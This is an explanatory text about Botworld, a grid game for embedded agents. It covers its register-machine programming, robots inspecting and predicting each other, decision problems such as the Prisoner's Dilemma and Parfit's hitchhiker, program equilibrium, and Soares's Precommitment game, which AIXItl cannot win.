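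Suppose P inspects Q in step 7. Q's machine wrote its command for step 7 during step 6, and the rules have already removed that command from the register, so P receives Q's memory with an empty output register. P can see from the public account what Q has just done, but not what Q will do in step 8. Q's machine will write that command in the computation phase of step 7, using input that is not in P's copy.

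To predict that command, P simulates the rules' next update of Q. It takes the copy of Q's memory, replaces the old input with the one Q is about to receive, and runs it for as many ticks as Q's speed allows. P can reconstruct most of this input from its own, because both robots receive the same account of the step and differ only in their positions in the list. If Q appeared to pass, P has to simulate two cases, because Q's input may contain the signal for an invalid command. If Q inspected a third robot in the same step, Q's input includes that robot's memory, which P does not have, and the prediction may fail. A program could exploit this by inspecting another robot in every step and basing its next command on what it finds.

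Q also learns from its input that P has inspected it. Q may react by behaving differently or even rewriting its own program, so P's copy can be out of date by the end of the step. A complete simulation of Q includes this reaction, but a quick scan of the program for a suspicious instruction might miss it.

Copying all the inspected memories before any machine runs lets the machines run in any order with the same result. If Q's memory were copied after its machine had run, P could read Q's next command directly from the output register. But P's machine would have to wait for Q's, and if the two inspected each other, each would have to wait for the other. Copying beforehand also means that P has to predict Q's command, as a dilemma with a predictor requires. P runs in the same phase as Q, so P's command for step 8 can depend on what it expects Q to do in step 8.

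P can make this prediction without simulating itself. Once Q has its input, nothing outside Q can affect its machine until the run is over, so P only has to simulate that machine for a limited number of ticks. Prediction is harder when the robots inspect each other, because Q may be simulating P. A full simulation of Q then includes a simulation of P, and two robots with equal processors cannot both complete a full simulation of the other.

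P still needs enough speed and memory. If Q runs for 100 ticks and P takes 1,000 ticks to simulate each of them, P needs a processor of speed 100,000 for the simulation alone. A slower P could continue the simulation over several steps, but Q would meanwhile have acted. A designer can provide the necessary speed by changing a single number, which is much easier than fitting a fast predictor into Core War. A shortage of memory can be harder to notice. If a robot's input is too large for its input register, the rules cut off the end, which is where the result of an inspection appears. A robot with too small a register could therefore inspect another successfully but receive only part of its program, or none.

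### Why the score goes to a place

A player's score counts only what robots in the home square are carrying at the end. Suppose a robot in that square carries items worth 3 and 5, and an item worth 10 lies on the ground there. The player scores 8. If somebody else's robot comes in carrying an item worth 4, the score rises to 12. Destroying that robot in the last step would drop its item on the ground and bring the score back to 8.

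Botworld scores each player on what is in a home square rather than on what each robot has collected, because it can become unclear which robot belongs to which player. A player's program may spread to ten robots and lose the one it started in, and an enemy may take that robot apart and use its frame for a robot of its own. Scoring by robot would then require a rule for whether the player's robot is the one with the old frame or the one with the old program, and the code keeps no record of owners. A home square stays where it is whatever happens to the robots. Scoring by square also lets a robot sacrifice itself, or hand its goods to a successor, without any loss to its player.

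*Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (2008) sketches a different setup, in which virtual robots compete in a cellular automaton. At every step a referee finds the robots, notes their positions and decides whether each is dead or alive. The robots' destructive actions do not affect the referee, although the paper points out that they could in a more complex game, as in the real world. Botworld's robots cannot interfere with the scoring either, since no command can move a home square or change the value of an item. But Botworld's scoring only has to examine one square at the end, and never has to decide whether a robot has survived.

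In Soares's original code, all the players in a game share a single list of values. Moving an item from one player's home square to another's takes from the first player exactly what it gives the second, so two players cannot both gain by exchanging goods. The prisoner's dilemma that came with version 1.1 needs values that differ between players. Each robot holds an item worth $1 to its own player and $2 to the other player, and must decide whether to carry it into the other player's home square.

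## Programming a robot: the machine inside it

A program controls everything a Botworld robot does. It runs on the robot's register machine, a simple computer inside the robot. Register 0 holds the program, register 1 holds the input, and register 2 holds the output, which is the robot's next command. The programmer can use any other registers freely, but no instruction can change a register's size limit.

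The processor's speed limits how many ticks the machine can run in each step. When the machine reaches that limit, it pauses and resumes in the next step. A Botworld robot that has no command ready by then misses its turn. A robot cannot install a faster processor in itself and can only build a new robot that has one.

### Everything is a tree

All data in the registers are constrees. A constree is either `Nil`, the empty tree, or `Cons a b`, a node whose branches `a` and `b` are also constrees. Its size is the number of `Cons` nodes it contains, so `Nil` takes up no space. A register's limit is the size of the largest constree it can hold.

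`Nil` stands for "false" and `Cons Nil Nil` for "true". A list is a chain of nodes ending in `Nil`, where each node has one element on its left and the rest of the list on its right. A number is a list of binary digits, lowest digit first, with "false" for 0 and "true" for 1. A command is a node with the command's code number on its left and any details on its right.

The command "pass" has code number 6 and no details. In binary, 6 is 110, so its digits from the lowest up are 0, 1 and 1:

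```
6    = Cons Nil (Cons (Cons Nil Nil) (Cons (Cons Nil Nil) Nil))
Pass = Cons 6 Nil
     = Cons (Cons Nil (Cons (Cons Nil Nil) (Cons (Cons Nil Nil) Nil))) Nil
```

"Pass" has size 6 because its list of digits has three nodes, the two 1s add one node each, and one more node joins the number to the empty details. "Move north" has code number 0 and direction 0, so it is `Cons Nil Nil`, with size 1.

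That tree also stands for "true", and as an instruction in a program it means "empty register 0". Constrees have no type labels, so a tree's meaning depends on where the program puts it. Suppose a robot builds the command "lift item 0" directly in register 2, which takes three instructions. If its ticks run out after the first or second, register 2 holds an unfinished tree that happens to mean "move north", and the robot moves away from the item. A safer program builds the command in a spare register and copies it to register 2 in a single tick.

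### Four instructions

Soares's code gives the machine four instructions, which refer to registers by number:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| Nilify *t* | Empties register *t* |
| Construct *a b t* | Puts a new node in *t*, with copies of the contents of *a* and *b* as its branches |
| Deconstruct *s a b* | Copies the left branch of the tree in *s* to *a* and the right branch to *b* |
| CopyIfNil *c s t* | Copies the contents of *s* to *t* if *c* is empty, and otherwise does nothing |

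The language has no arithmetic, and its only test is whether a register is empty. To add two numbers, a program has to take their lists of digits apart and build a new one. The language also has no jump instruction, but a program can jump by copying other code into register 0. If it does this with CopyIfNil, the jump depends on whether another register is empty.

Ticks are a rather crude measure of effort. Copying a tree takes one tick whether it has one node or ten thousand, but comparing two trees means taking both apart node by node. A robot that has isolated another robot's program in one of its registers can therefore copy it in one tick, but needs many more to check whether it is the program it was looking for.

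### Programs that use themselves up

The machine removes each instruction from register 0 just before carrying it out, so the register contains only the instructions still to come. The rules never refill it, so the machine stops for good when the instructions run out. The robot stays where it is and keeps its possessions, but it issues no more valid commands.

To keep a robot acting, its program has to put itself back into register 0. It cannot use register 0 as the source, since its first instructions are already gone, so the programmer stores a second copy elsewhere. A robot that does nothing but pass can be set up like this:

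| Register | Contents at the start | Size of contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program | 36 |
| 1 | Empty, until the rules write the input | 0 |
| 2 | "Pass", as the first command | 6 |
| 3 | `Nil`, permanently | 0 |
| 4 | "Pass" | 6 |
| 5 | A copy of the program | 36 |

The program has two instructions:

```
CopyIfNil 3 4 2
CopyIfNil 3 5 0
```

Register 3 is always empty, so both instructions always copy. The first writes "pass" to the output register, and the second restores the program.

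At speed 2, the machine executes both instructions in every step. After the first tick, register 2 contains "pass" and register 0 contains only the second instruction. On the second tick, the machine removes that instruction, briefly leaving register 0 empty, and then copies the full program back from register 5, so each step ends with a valid command and a complete program.

At speed 1, the machine executes only one of them per step:

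| Step | Command the rules read | What the machine does | Register 0 afterwards | Register 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Pass", from the designer | Writes "pass" | Second instruction only | "Pass" |
| 2 | "Pass" | Restores the program | Both instructions | Empty |
| 3 | None, so invalid | Writes "pass" | Second instruction only | "Pass" |
| 4 | "Pass" | Restores the program | Both instructions | Empty |
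| 5 | None, so invalid | Writes "pass" | Second instruction only | "Pass" |

From step 3 on, every second command is invalid. This does no harm here, because an invalid command has the same effect as passing, but a robot with the same program and a more useful command would work at half speed. The table also shows that register 0 can be misleading, since another robot inspecting it would find half a program in step 2 and a whole one in step 3. A predictor that checks particular registers, as Omega does in one of Botworld's games, has to allow for this.

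Robots with self-restoring programs also need more register space to reproduce. If a robot builds a copy of itself, its build command has to fill both register 0 and the spare register of the new robot. The command then contains the program twice, so it needs an output register more than twice the program's size. To save space, the builder can put only the restoring instruction into the new robot's register 0. The new robot's machine then loads the full program on its first tick.

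### Crashes

Four kinds of mistake cause an error: an instruction the machine cannot decode, a reference to a register that does not exist, an attempt to take `Nil` apart, and a tree too large for its register. If register 2 in the example had a limit of five nodes, the program would crash on its first tick, because "pass" has six.

Any error empties all the robot's registers, including the one with the spare copy of the program. The robot keeps its body and its possessions, which still count towards the score if it is in a home square, but it can't act again unless another robot destroys and rebuilds it. After an invalid command, the robot loses only one turn. Soares's code lists invalid output as a fifth kind of error but never uses it.

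Clearing everything is harsh, but it makes crashes predictable, because the result is the same whatever went wrong. However, other robots can cause a crash. If the rules have cut off an input that was too large, a program that takes it apart without checking may find `Nil` where it expects a list of items, and crash. A rival could cause this without attacking, by walking into the square with a large inventory, which makes everyone's input longer. A careful program tests for `Nil` before every Deconstruct, which takes extra ticks.

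### Waiting for the next step

A fast processor can also cause a program to overwrite its own commands. At speed 100, the example program runs 50 times in every step, which makes no difference when it writes the same command each time. But if a program repeatedly writes "move north" and then "lift item 0", each command overwrites the one before it, and the robot carries out whichever is in register 2 when the ticks run out.

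The machine has no instruction for pausing until the next step, but a program can detect when a new step has begun. The rules empty register 2 whenever they read a command, so once a program has written one, it can keep checking register 2 until it is empty. Suppose one register, called MAIN here, contains the main program, another called WAIT contains the waiting loop, and a third called NIL is always empty. The loop then needs two instructions:

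```
CopyIfNil 2 MAIN 0
CopyIfNil NIL WAIT 0
```

While register 2 contains a command, the first instruction does nothing and the second reloads the loop. When register 2 is empty, the first instruction replaces the loop with the main program.

Suppose the processor has speed 10 and the main program takes four ticks, the last of which loads the loop. In the first step, the machine spends the other six ticks running the loop three times. The rules then take the command and write the new input. On the first tick of the next step, the machine finds register 2 empty and loads the main program, which runs on ticks 2 to 5. That leaves five ticks, so the step ends halfway through a pass of the loop. As a result, the main program starts one tick later in the following step. The delay is never more than two ticks.

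If a main program needs more ticks than one step provides, the robot misses turns while it calculates. The rules also replace the input during the calculation, so the program must first copy the input to a register large enough to hold it.

### What the small language costs

A tiny language suits robots that reason about programs. A proof of what a robot will do has to cover only four instructions, each of which changes at most two registers besides using itself up. The robot has a limited number of ticks per step, so a simulation of the machine always finishes, even if the program contains an endless loop.

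Writing such a simulation as a robot program is much harder. If a robot loaded another robot's program into its own register 0, that program would overwrite the first robot's registers, might never return control, and could crash and wipe the first robot's memory. The first robot therefore has to keep a copy of the other robot's registers as a list and work through the program one instruction at a time. For each instruction, it has to decode it, walk along the list to the right register, change that register and put the list back together.

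It also needs Botworld's own rules in constree form to predict what happens in a whole square. Soares's code for a single step adds up the weights of items, compares the total with a robot's strength, and counts attacks and shields. Each of these takes a line or two of Haskell, but in constree somebody has to build each one from the four instructions. The technical report says that encoding Botworld in this language is not trivial, and suggests that an easier language could replace it for particular decision problems.

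Botworld's language makes complex robot programs hard to write, but a long program need not be too slow or too large to run, because a designer can give a processor any speed and a register any limit. One reader of the Botworld announcement doubted that anyone would produce interesting examples of robots gaining by analysing each other's programs, arguing that technical limits ruled out automated theorem proving and complex planning. The difficulty of writing the programs partly supports this doubt. A reader who tried the robots in the first example game found that their actions were all fixed in advance and involved no reasoning.

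Version 1.1 made the writing somewhat easier with a helper language called ct, which *Exploring Botworld* describes. A ct program refers to registers by name, and the programmer can write a command such as `Inspect 1` without working out its tree. The instruction `WRITE` copies a register to the output and `EXEC` copies one into register 0, provided that there is a register called NIL and it is empty. If the two stored trees are in registers called PASS and LOOP, the example program becomes:

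```
WRITE PASS
EXEC LOOP
```

A tool called ct2hs translates the result into Haskell, ready for use in a game. Version 1.1 also has some simple debugging tools. If the programmer gives no limit for a register, ct makes it exactly large enough for its initial contents. This is convenient for code that never changes, but a robot that later tries to store a longer version there will crash.

The remedy is only partial. Each ct instruction becomes exactly one constree instruction, so a programmer can still count ticks by counting lines, but must build addition, comparison and simulation by hand. MIRI hoped that Botworld would make proposed agent designs easier to visualise, but a long program of copies and tree operations does little to help, even with named registers. When the reader's doubts about theorem proving came up, somebody joked that the next version would presumably accept programs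 in Coq, a language for machine-checked proofs. A later version of Botworld moved in that direction by replacing the constree language with CakeML, a functional programming language with a machine-checked definition.

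## Writing a decision problem as a game

A programmed robot needs something to decide. In Botworld, a decision problem is a game: a starting grid with players, home squares, item values and a number of steps. The designer arranges these so that the ordinary rules produce the intended payoffs:

1. Draw the grid, including any walls, and give each player a home square.
2. Set the value of each item to each player, and the number of steps.
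3. Place the robots, and write the programs of those that no player controls.
4. For each combination of choices, work out what the robots in each home square will be carrying at the end.
5. Check that the resulting payoffs have the structure of the intended dilemma.
6. Go through all the other commands and look for one that lets a robot escape the dilemma.

The players then fill the registers of their own robots. The search for escapes is easy to neglect, because a payoff table leaves out many actions that the rules allow.

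### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma in version 1.1 has two squares, one home square for each player, and lasts one step. Each robot starts at home with an item worth $1 to its own player and $2 to the other. It either stays there or carries the item into the other player's square.

If both robots stay, each player scores $1. If both move, they swap places and each player scores $2 for the visitor's item. If only the left robot moves, the left home square is empty and the left player scores nothing. The right player scores $1 for the robot that stayed and $2 for the visitor. With the left player's score first, the payoffs are:

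| | Right robot moves | Right robot stays |
|---|---|---|
| Left robot moves | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Left robot stays | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The same numbers appear in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). Staying earns a player $1 more than moving, whatever the other robot does, yet both players earn more if both robots move than if both stay. Other values produce the same structure, as long as moving gives the other player more than the mover gives up. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), for example, Oesterheld describes the dilemma as a choice between raising your own utility by one and raising the other player's by three.

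None of the other commands helps a robot in this game. It has nothing to lift and nothing to build with, and no other robot is in its square. It could drop its item or destroy itself, but the item would then be on the ground, where it doesn't count for any robot.

A longer game would let a robot escape the decision problem by force. With four steps, the left robot could move into the right square, destroy the other robot, lift its item and carry both items home. If the right robot had no shield and stayed where it was, the left player would score 3, the highest payoff, and the right player would score 0. The right robot's choice between moving and staying would no longer matter.

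In a one-step game, the robot's program has no effect on the score, because Soares's code reads commands before it runs any machine. The only command that counts is the one the player loaded in advance. To let the program choose, a designer can add a step and fix the first command as "pass".

Soares and Fallenstein consider the case where both players use the same program. Causal decision theory rates an action by what it causes and holds everything else fixed. If the other robot moves with probability *p*, moving earns 2*p* and staying earns 2*p* + 1, so staying is the better choice under this theory. Many decision theorists accept this even for identical agents. Soares and Fallenstein object that two copies cannot act differently, so each earns 2 if they move and 1 if they stay. Moving is also better against an opponent that makes the same choice as you 90 per cent of the time, earning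 1.8 on average compared with 1.2 for staying.

Botworld can pit copies of a program against each other because, on a grid two squares wide with no walls, "move east" takes either robot to the other square. The copies' situations still differ slightly, because each robot's input includes the type number of the item it carries, and the two items need different numbers since the players value them differently. The copies are guaranteed to act alike only if their program ignores this number.

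### The Stag Hunt

The Stag Hunt in *Exploring Botworld* has five robots: two player robots, two hares and a stag. Each hare carries one low-value item and has no shield. The stag carries two high-value items and has one shield. A player robot has just enough time to attack one animal, take one item and get home.

Only a joint attack brings down the stag, and a lone hunter has no time for a second try. Suppose a hare's item is worth 1, each of the stag's items is worth 3, and each hunter has a hare of its own within reach:

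| | Right robot hunts stag | Right robot hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Left robot hunts stag | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Left robot hunts hare | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a stag hunt, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither hunter gains by abandoning a cooperating partner. Each hunter does best by matching the other's choice, and hunting the stag is worthwhile if the probability that the other will do so is above one third. Reading the other hunter's program would reveal its choice, but neither hunter has enough steps to do this.

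The dilemma depends on the exact number of steps. With one more step, a lone hunter could attack the stag twice, first using up the shield and then destroying the stag. It would score 3 without help, and nobody would have a reason to hunt hares. The animals also have to stay where they are, which an empty program is enough to ensure.

The hunters' programs also need a rule for assigning the two items, such as following the robots' order in the square's list, so that the hunters don't both reach for the same one.

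### A robot that predicts yours

Newcomb's problem is the standard example of a choice that somebody has predicted. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and otherwise nothing. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) considers a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time. Agents then average $990,000 if they take only box B and $11,000 if they take both. An agent that follows causal decision theory still takes both, because its choice cannot change what is already in box B.

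A problem is Newcomb-like if something in the environment depends on how the agent decides, without the agent's action causing it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) makes this precise by adding "dependants" to the problem. If the agent's policy is π₀, dependant *j* follows the policy

$$\pi_j = F_j(\pi_0)$$

where *F_j* is a fixed function. For an exact copy of the agent, *F_j* returns the same policy. For Newcomb's predictor, it turns "take only box B" into "fill box B". In Botworld, inspection and simulation can provide this dependence without any special rule.

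Parfit's hitchhiker is a Newcomb-like problem about a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver will take him to town only if she expects him to pay on arrival, but once he is there he no longer needs her. Botworld's technical report mentions a variant in which a robot simulates yours and drops a valuable item only if it predicts that yours will hand over a less valuable one.

One way to build it uses two squares, your home square and a meeting square where both robots start. The driver carries an item worth $10 to you, and your robot carries one worth $1. The game lasts five steps:

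| Step | Driver | Your robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspects your robot | Waits |
| 2 | Drops the $10 item if it predicts payment | Waits |
| 3 | Waits | Lifts the $10 item |
| 4 | Waits | Drops the $1 item as payment, or goes home with both |
| 5 | Waits | Goes home, if it has paid |

You score $10 if your robot receives the item and pays, and $11 if it keeps both items. If the driver drops nothing, your robot can go home with its own item, and you score $1.

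The driver needs shields, or your robot could destroy it and take the item. Your robot can attack once per step and would have to destroy the driver by step 3 to have time to lift the item and get home, so three shields are enough. The shields also stop your robot from reading the driver's program. Your robot must have no shields, because a shield would block the driver's inspection. If there were a sixth step, your robot could drop its payment in step 4, pick it up again in step 5 and still get home, so the driver would have to predict more than whether your robot drops the payment.

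At step 4, a robot that follows causal decision theory compares $11 for leaving with $10 for paying, and leaves. The driver's simulation predicts this, so you score $1. Evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news of it would be, does no better, because the robot has already seen the driver drop the item and leaving is no longer evidence that the driver won't. *Functional Decision Theory* finds the same result in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking both boxes when the agent sees that they are full, so the predictor leaves box B empty.

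Under functional decision theory, the agent instead chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, given that the predictor's forecast depends on the same procedure. Soares and Fallenstein reach a similar answer by having the agent choose a policy, a rule from observations to actions, before taking its observations into account. In the hitchhiker game, a policy of paying earns $10 and a policy of leaving earns $1.

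The driver doesn't have to be very accurate for paying to be the better choice. If it predicts correctly with probability *q*, a robot that pays earns 1 + 9*q* on average and a robot that leaves earns 11 − 10*q*. Paying earns more when *q* exceeds 10/19, or about 53 per cent. The driver in Botworld could reach that accuracy with a quick test that misjudges some programs.

A program that always pays would win this game without any reasoning, so a designer needs a second game in which paying is a mistake. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who has an agent's source code and a virus that will cost both the blackmailer and the agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The blackmailer releases the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is released, an agent that follows causal decision theory pays, because $100 million is less than $150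 million, whereas an agent that would refuse never faces the threat.

### What a prediction costs

To find out whether your robot will pay in step 4, the driver has to simulate its machine in steps 1, 2 and 3 and work out what your robot will see in each step if the driver drops the item and then waits. The driver doesn't have to simulate its own program, because it is predicting the result of a fixed series of its own commands.

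With the earlier figures of 100 ticks per step and 1,000 ticks to simulate each of them, the three runs take 300,000 ticks, not counting the calculation of what your robot sees, and the driver has to finish them in step 1. In a longer game, it could spread the work over *w* steps, but your robot's machine would keep running in the meantime and the driver would have to simulate those runs too. If the driver's speed is *V*, it needs

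$$wV \ge (w+2)\times 100\times 1000$$

This requires a speed of 300,000 if the calculation takes one step, 200,000 if it takes two and 120,000 if it takes ten. However long the calculation takes, the driver needs a speed above 100,000 to catch up.

Two robots cannot both complete such a calculation about each other. If each robot in a Prisoner's Dilemma simulates the other and moves only if the other will move, the two programs fall into an infinite regress, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues note in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). In Botworld, the regress stops when the ticks run out. A robot of speed 1,000,000 can simulate only 1,000 ticks of its opponent, and in those ticks the simulated opponent can simulate only one tick of the robot.

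The outcome then depends on which command each program wrote before it started simulating. If both wrote "stay", both stay, even though each would have moved if its simulation had shown the other moving. If both wrote "move", they cooperate, but a third program can exploit them by idling for its first 1,000 ticks before choosing to stay, because their simulations of it end before it chooses. The hitchhiker game avoids the regress because only the driver can read its opponent.

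### Which problems are fair

Defenders of causal decision theory can argue that the driver rewards irrational robots, so a low score doesn't count against the theory. They also argue that taking only box B always leaves a free $1,000 behind. *Functional Decision Theory* answers that this argument assumes the causal way of imagining alternatives, in which the agent's action changes but the prediction stays the same. Every theory has its own version of the argument, so the paper instead compares theories by how much utility they achieve.

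That standard requires some limit on which problems count, because a designer can construct a problem that makes any given program lose. Barasz and colleagues give the example of an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. X does worse against this opponent than other programs would, but only because of its identity.

One could require that the payoff depend only on what a program does or would do, not on how it is written. Opponents that Barasz and colleagues call behavioural fit this limit, because they treat two programs alike if the programs provably act alike against every opponent. The driver passes a similar test if its simulation is accurate, since replacing your robot's program with one that issues the same commands in every situation would not change the driver's decision. In Botworld, the two programs must also issue their commands at the same time, because a slower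 one can miss a turn.

Even under this limit, a designer can create an unfair problem. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, a program that always defects. TrollBot responds only to behaviour, but it penalises programs for sensibly defecting against DefectBot, which is a different game. A stricter limit would make the outcome depend only on what the agent does or would do in the problem at hand. The hitchhiker game meets this limit because the driver cares only whether your robot would pay in that game.

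One argument against excluding how a program is written from the game is that other agents can read an embedded agent's program and respond to its details. A Botworld robot can also rewrite itself, so if another robot rewards a particular program, the first robot may be able to install it in time. MIRI's Precommitment game relies on this. Failing such a game seems a fair criticism of a theory if the robot could have known about the reward and had time to earn it, but the failure shows very little if the rewarded program was arbitrary and the robot had no chance to install it.

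### Programs that read each other without a grid

Game theorists study programs that can read each other but have no bodies or surrounding world. In Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and outputs an action. The programs are in equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit the program CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Each then scores 2, and a player who switches to another program makes CliqueBot defect and scores at most 1. Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind in 2004, but Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call his equilibria very brittle in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Even a small difference in code makes two CliqueBots defect. Cooper and colleagues instead study programs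 that run their opponents and respond the same way to any two that act alike.

Barasz and colleagues use proof instead of simulation. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal theory of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The theorem that leads an agent to take five dollars instead of ten also lets two programs cooperate without simulating each other, even if they are written in different languages.

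FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn more. PrudentBot avoids this by requiring a second proof, in a slightly stronger theory, that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. With the payoffs from the Botworld game, each program in the left column scores:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
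| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A grid would make these results harder to obtain and add details irrelevant to whether two programs can cooperate by reading each other. FairBot reasons only about the two programs, but a robot version would also need Botworld's rules, the positions of the items and a proof search written in constree. A finite FairBot checks every proof up to some length, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with that length.

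A grid world is useful for studying how agents come to read each other's source code. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code one of the most artificial parts of their setup. In Botworld, by contrast, a robot has to lower its shields to let another read its program, and the other may prefer to destroy the exposed robot and take its item.

The grid also fixes when a robot's memory is read, which can determine the result. Soares and Fallenstein show that an agent following causal decision theory would rewrite itself before somebody copies it, if the rewrite will improve how the copy acts. Once the copy exists, the agent has no such reason to rewrite itself, because the rewrite can no longer affect the copy. In the hitchhiker game, the driver copies your robot's memory in step 1, before your robot's machine has run. A robot following causal decision theory would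 therefore leave without paying, and you would score $1. If the driver copied the memory one step later, in a game one step longer, the robot could first rewrite itself into one that pays, and you would score $10.

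## Running an agent to see where its theory fails: AIXI in the Precommitment game

Unlike the hitchhiker game, where the payoff depends on what a robot would do, the Precommitment game bases the payoff on the contents of the robot's registers, so two robots that issue the same commands can score differently. Soares published the game in 2014 to argue that when AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, runs on a machine inside the world, it loses the advantage Hutter had proved for it.

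### A promise that Omega can check

The grid has two squares, and the game lasts five steps. The left square is the player's home square. Rob, the player's robot, starts there with cargo worth $1 and a register machine large enough to run AIXItl. Omega, a robot with a fixed program, starts in the right square with shields and cargo worth $100. Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's only if Rob first commits to the trade in a way Omega can verify.

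Rob can't take the cargo by force. It needs step 1 to reach Omega, step 4 to lift the cargo and step 5 to get home. It could therefore attack only in steps 2 and 3, and two shields would stop both attempts. Soares adds that Rob may read Omega's program. Shields block inspections too, but if Omega had exactly two, Rob could use them up and inspect Omega in step 4. The inspection would come too late for the current game but would be useful if the two play again.

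Omega doesn't simulate Rob, because simulating a large AIXItl would take far too long. Instead it reads Rob's first eight registers and looks for one arrangement, which guarantees that Rob will drop its cargo in the next step. Omega turns away many robots that would have kept the bargain, but never trusts one that wouldn't. It requires the following, where X is any register the player chooses:

| Register | Required contents | How to write it in constree |
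|---|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing | `Nil` |
| 4 | The command "drop item 0" | The command's tree |
| 5 | A wait loop that runs register 6 once register 2 is empty | `CopyIfNil 2 6 0`, then `CopyIfNil 3 5 0` |
| 6 | A program that copies register 4 to register 2, then runs register 7 | `CopyIfNil 3 4 2`, then `CopyIfNil 3 7 0` |
| 7 | A wait loop that runs register X once register 2 is empty | `CopyIfNil 2 X 0`, then `CopyIfNil 3 7 0` |

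Register 0 must also be running the loop from register 5 when Omega inspects Rob, or the other registers would guarantee nothing. To collect the $100, Rob has to do this:

1. Move right. Then, before the step ends, write "pass" to register 2, put the other registers in order and start the loop.
2. Pass while Omega inspects it.
3. Drop the $1 cargo, while Omega drops the $100 cargo.
4. Lift the $100 cargo.
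5. Move left.

The wait loops are necessary because Rob's machine may execute thousands of ticks in one step. Without the loop in register 5, the machine would run past the required arrangement before Omega could see it. Without the loop in register 7, Rob could write "drop item 0" and then overwrite it with "pass" in the same step. Rob would then keep its own cargo, lift Omega's and go home with $101. The loop leaves the drop command untouched until the rules collect it. By the time the machine reaches register X, Rob has already dropped its cargo, so Omega can ignore everything after register 7.

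Omega doesn't need to know what Rob sees either, since no instruction in registers 5 to 7 uses the input. The driver in the hitchhiker game needed 300,000 ticks for its simulation, whereas Omega only has to compare a few small trees.

Version 1.1 of Botworld includes the game, and *Exploring Botworld* mentions a program, in the file Ideal.ct, that wins by carrying out a fixed sequence of actions. Soares wanted to know whether a general learner could discover that sequence for itself.

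### AIXItl as Rob's program

A learner can't be expected to win on its first attempt, so Soares made the game repeat. Rob's memory carries over between rounds if Rob survives. AIXItl runs on Rob's machine, reads observations from register 1 and writes actions to register 2. At the end of each round, its reward is the total value of everything carried by robots in the left square if Rob is there, and zero otherwise. Rob's input contains enough information to calculate this reward.

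With this wiring, AIXItl can never win, even by luck, because no sequence of commands produces the required register contents. It chooses only what goes in register 2, while Omega's decision depends on registers that hold AIXItl's own code or working data. AIXItl always runs the same program, so it can't switch to the required loop. Whatever its limits *l* and *t*, it earns at most $1 per round, while the short winning program earns $100. Even the uncomputable AIXI would do no better in Rob's position.

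The result doesn't contradict Hutter's theorem, because his setting makes expected reward a function of the policy, whereas here it depends on the program that carries out the policy. Suppose two robots issue the same commands (move right, pass, drop the cargo, lift an item, move left), but one uses Omega's arrangement and the other uses different code. The first gets $100 and the second at most $1, a difference that a theorem comparing policies can't capture.

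Nobody has run AIXItl in Botworld, and its computing time makes that unlikely for any interesting length. Soares's argument doesn't require a run, since it relies only on AIXItl being able to write to one register. A reader of *Exploring Botworld* suggested testing decision theories experimentally by having robots compete. Another replied that nobody could yet implement the theories in general, and that a situation simple enough to program each theory's action by hand is probably simple enough to work out the result without running anything. Like a worked example in mathematics, the Precommitment game is useful because anyone can check each step against the rules.

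### A game for a robot with no program

Soares had sketched a harsher game earlier, in a discussion with readers who doubted that AIXI had any special problem. It also has two squares, with the player's home square on the left. The player's robot starts there with nothing, and the robot on the right carries a very valuable item. That robot waits until a visitor has been in its square for two turns and then inspects the visitor's program. If the program is the smallest one that never acts, the robot moves left and carries the item into the player's home square. Otherwise it stays put. Soares gave the game three steps, although waiting, inspecting and moving would take longer under Botworld's rules.

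An agent wins by moving right and then erasing its own program. AIXI can move right and then pass forever, which looks the same from the outside, but its program is still there when the other robot inspects it.

Readers objected that Soares had described an agent that plans once and then stops learning. They argued that when passing failed to bring the item, AIXI would drop every hypothesis that had predicted success. They also thought it unfair to judge a learner on one short game. Soares answered that he had assumed AIXI was already trained, and he built repetition into the Precommitment game.

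No agent could improve at the do-nothing game through its own successes, even if the game were repeated. A robot that wins never learns that it won. It also has no program left, so in the next round it stays in the left square and the other robot has no visitor to inspect. Failing the game is therefore weak evidence of a flaw specific to AIXI. The Precommitment game avoids this problem because Rob can run any program after the trade.

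### HeatingUp

Few real situations involve someone reading an agent's code and demanding a particular text. Soares therefore described a third game, HeatingUp, in which the other player only measures temperature. Rob can cooperate or exploit, but needs a long computation to work out how to exploit. Omega can cooperate or defect. With Rob's payoff first, the results are:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
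|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Rob exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

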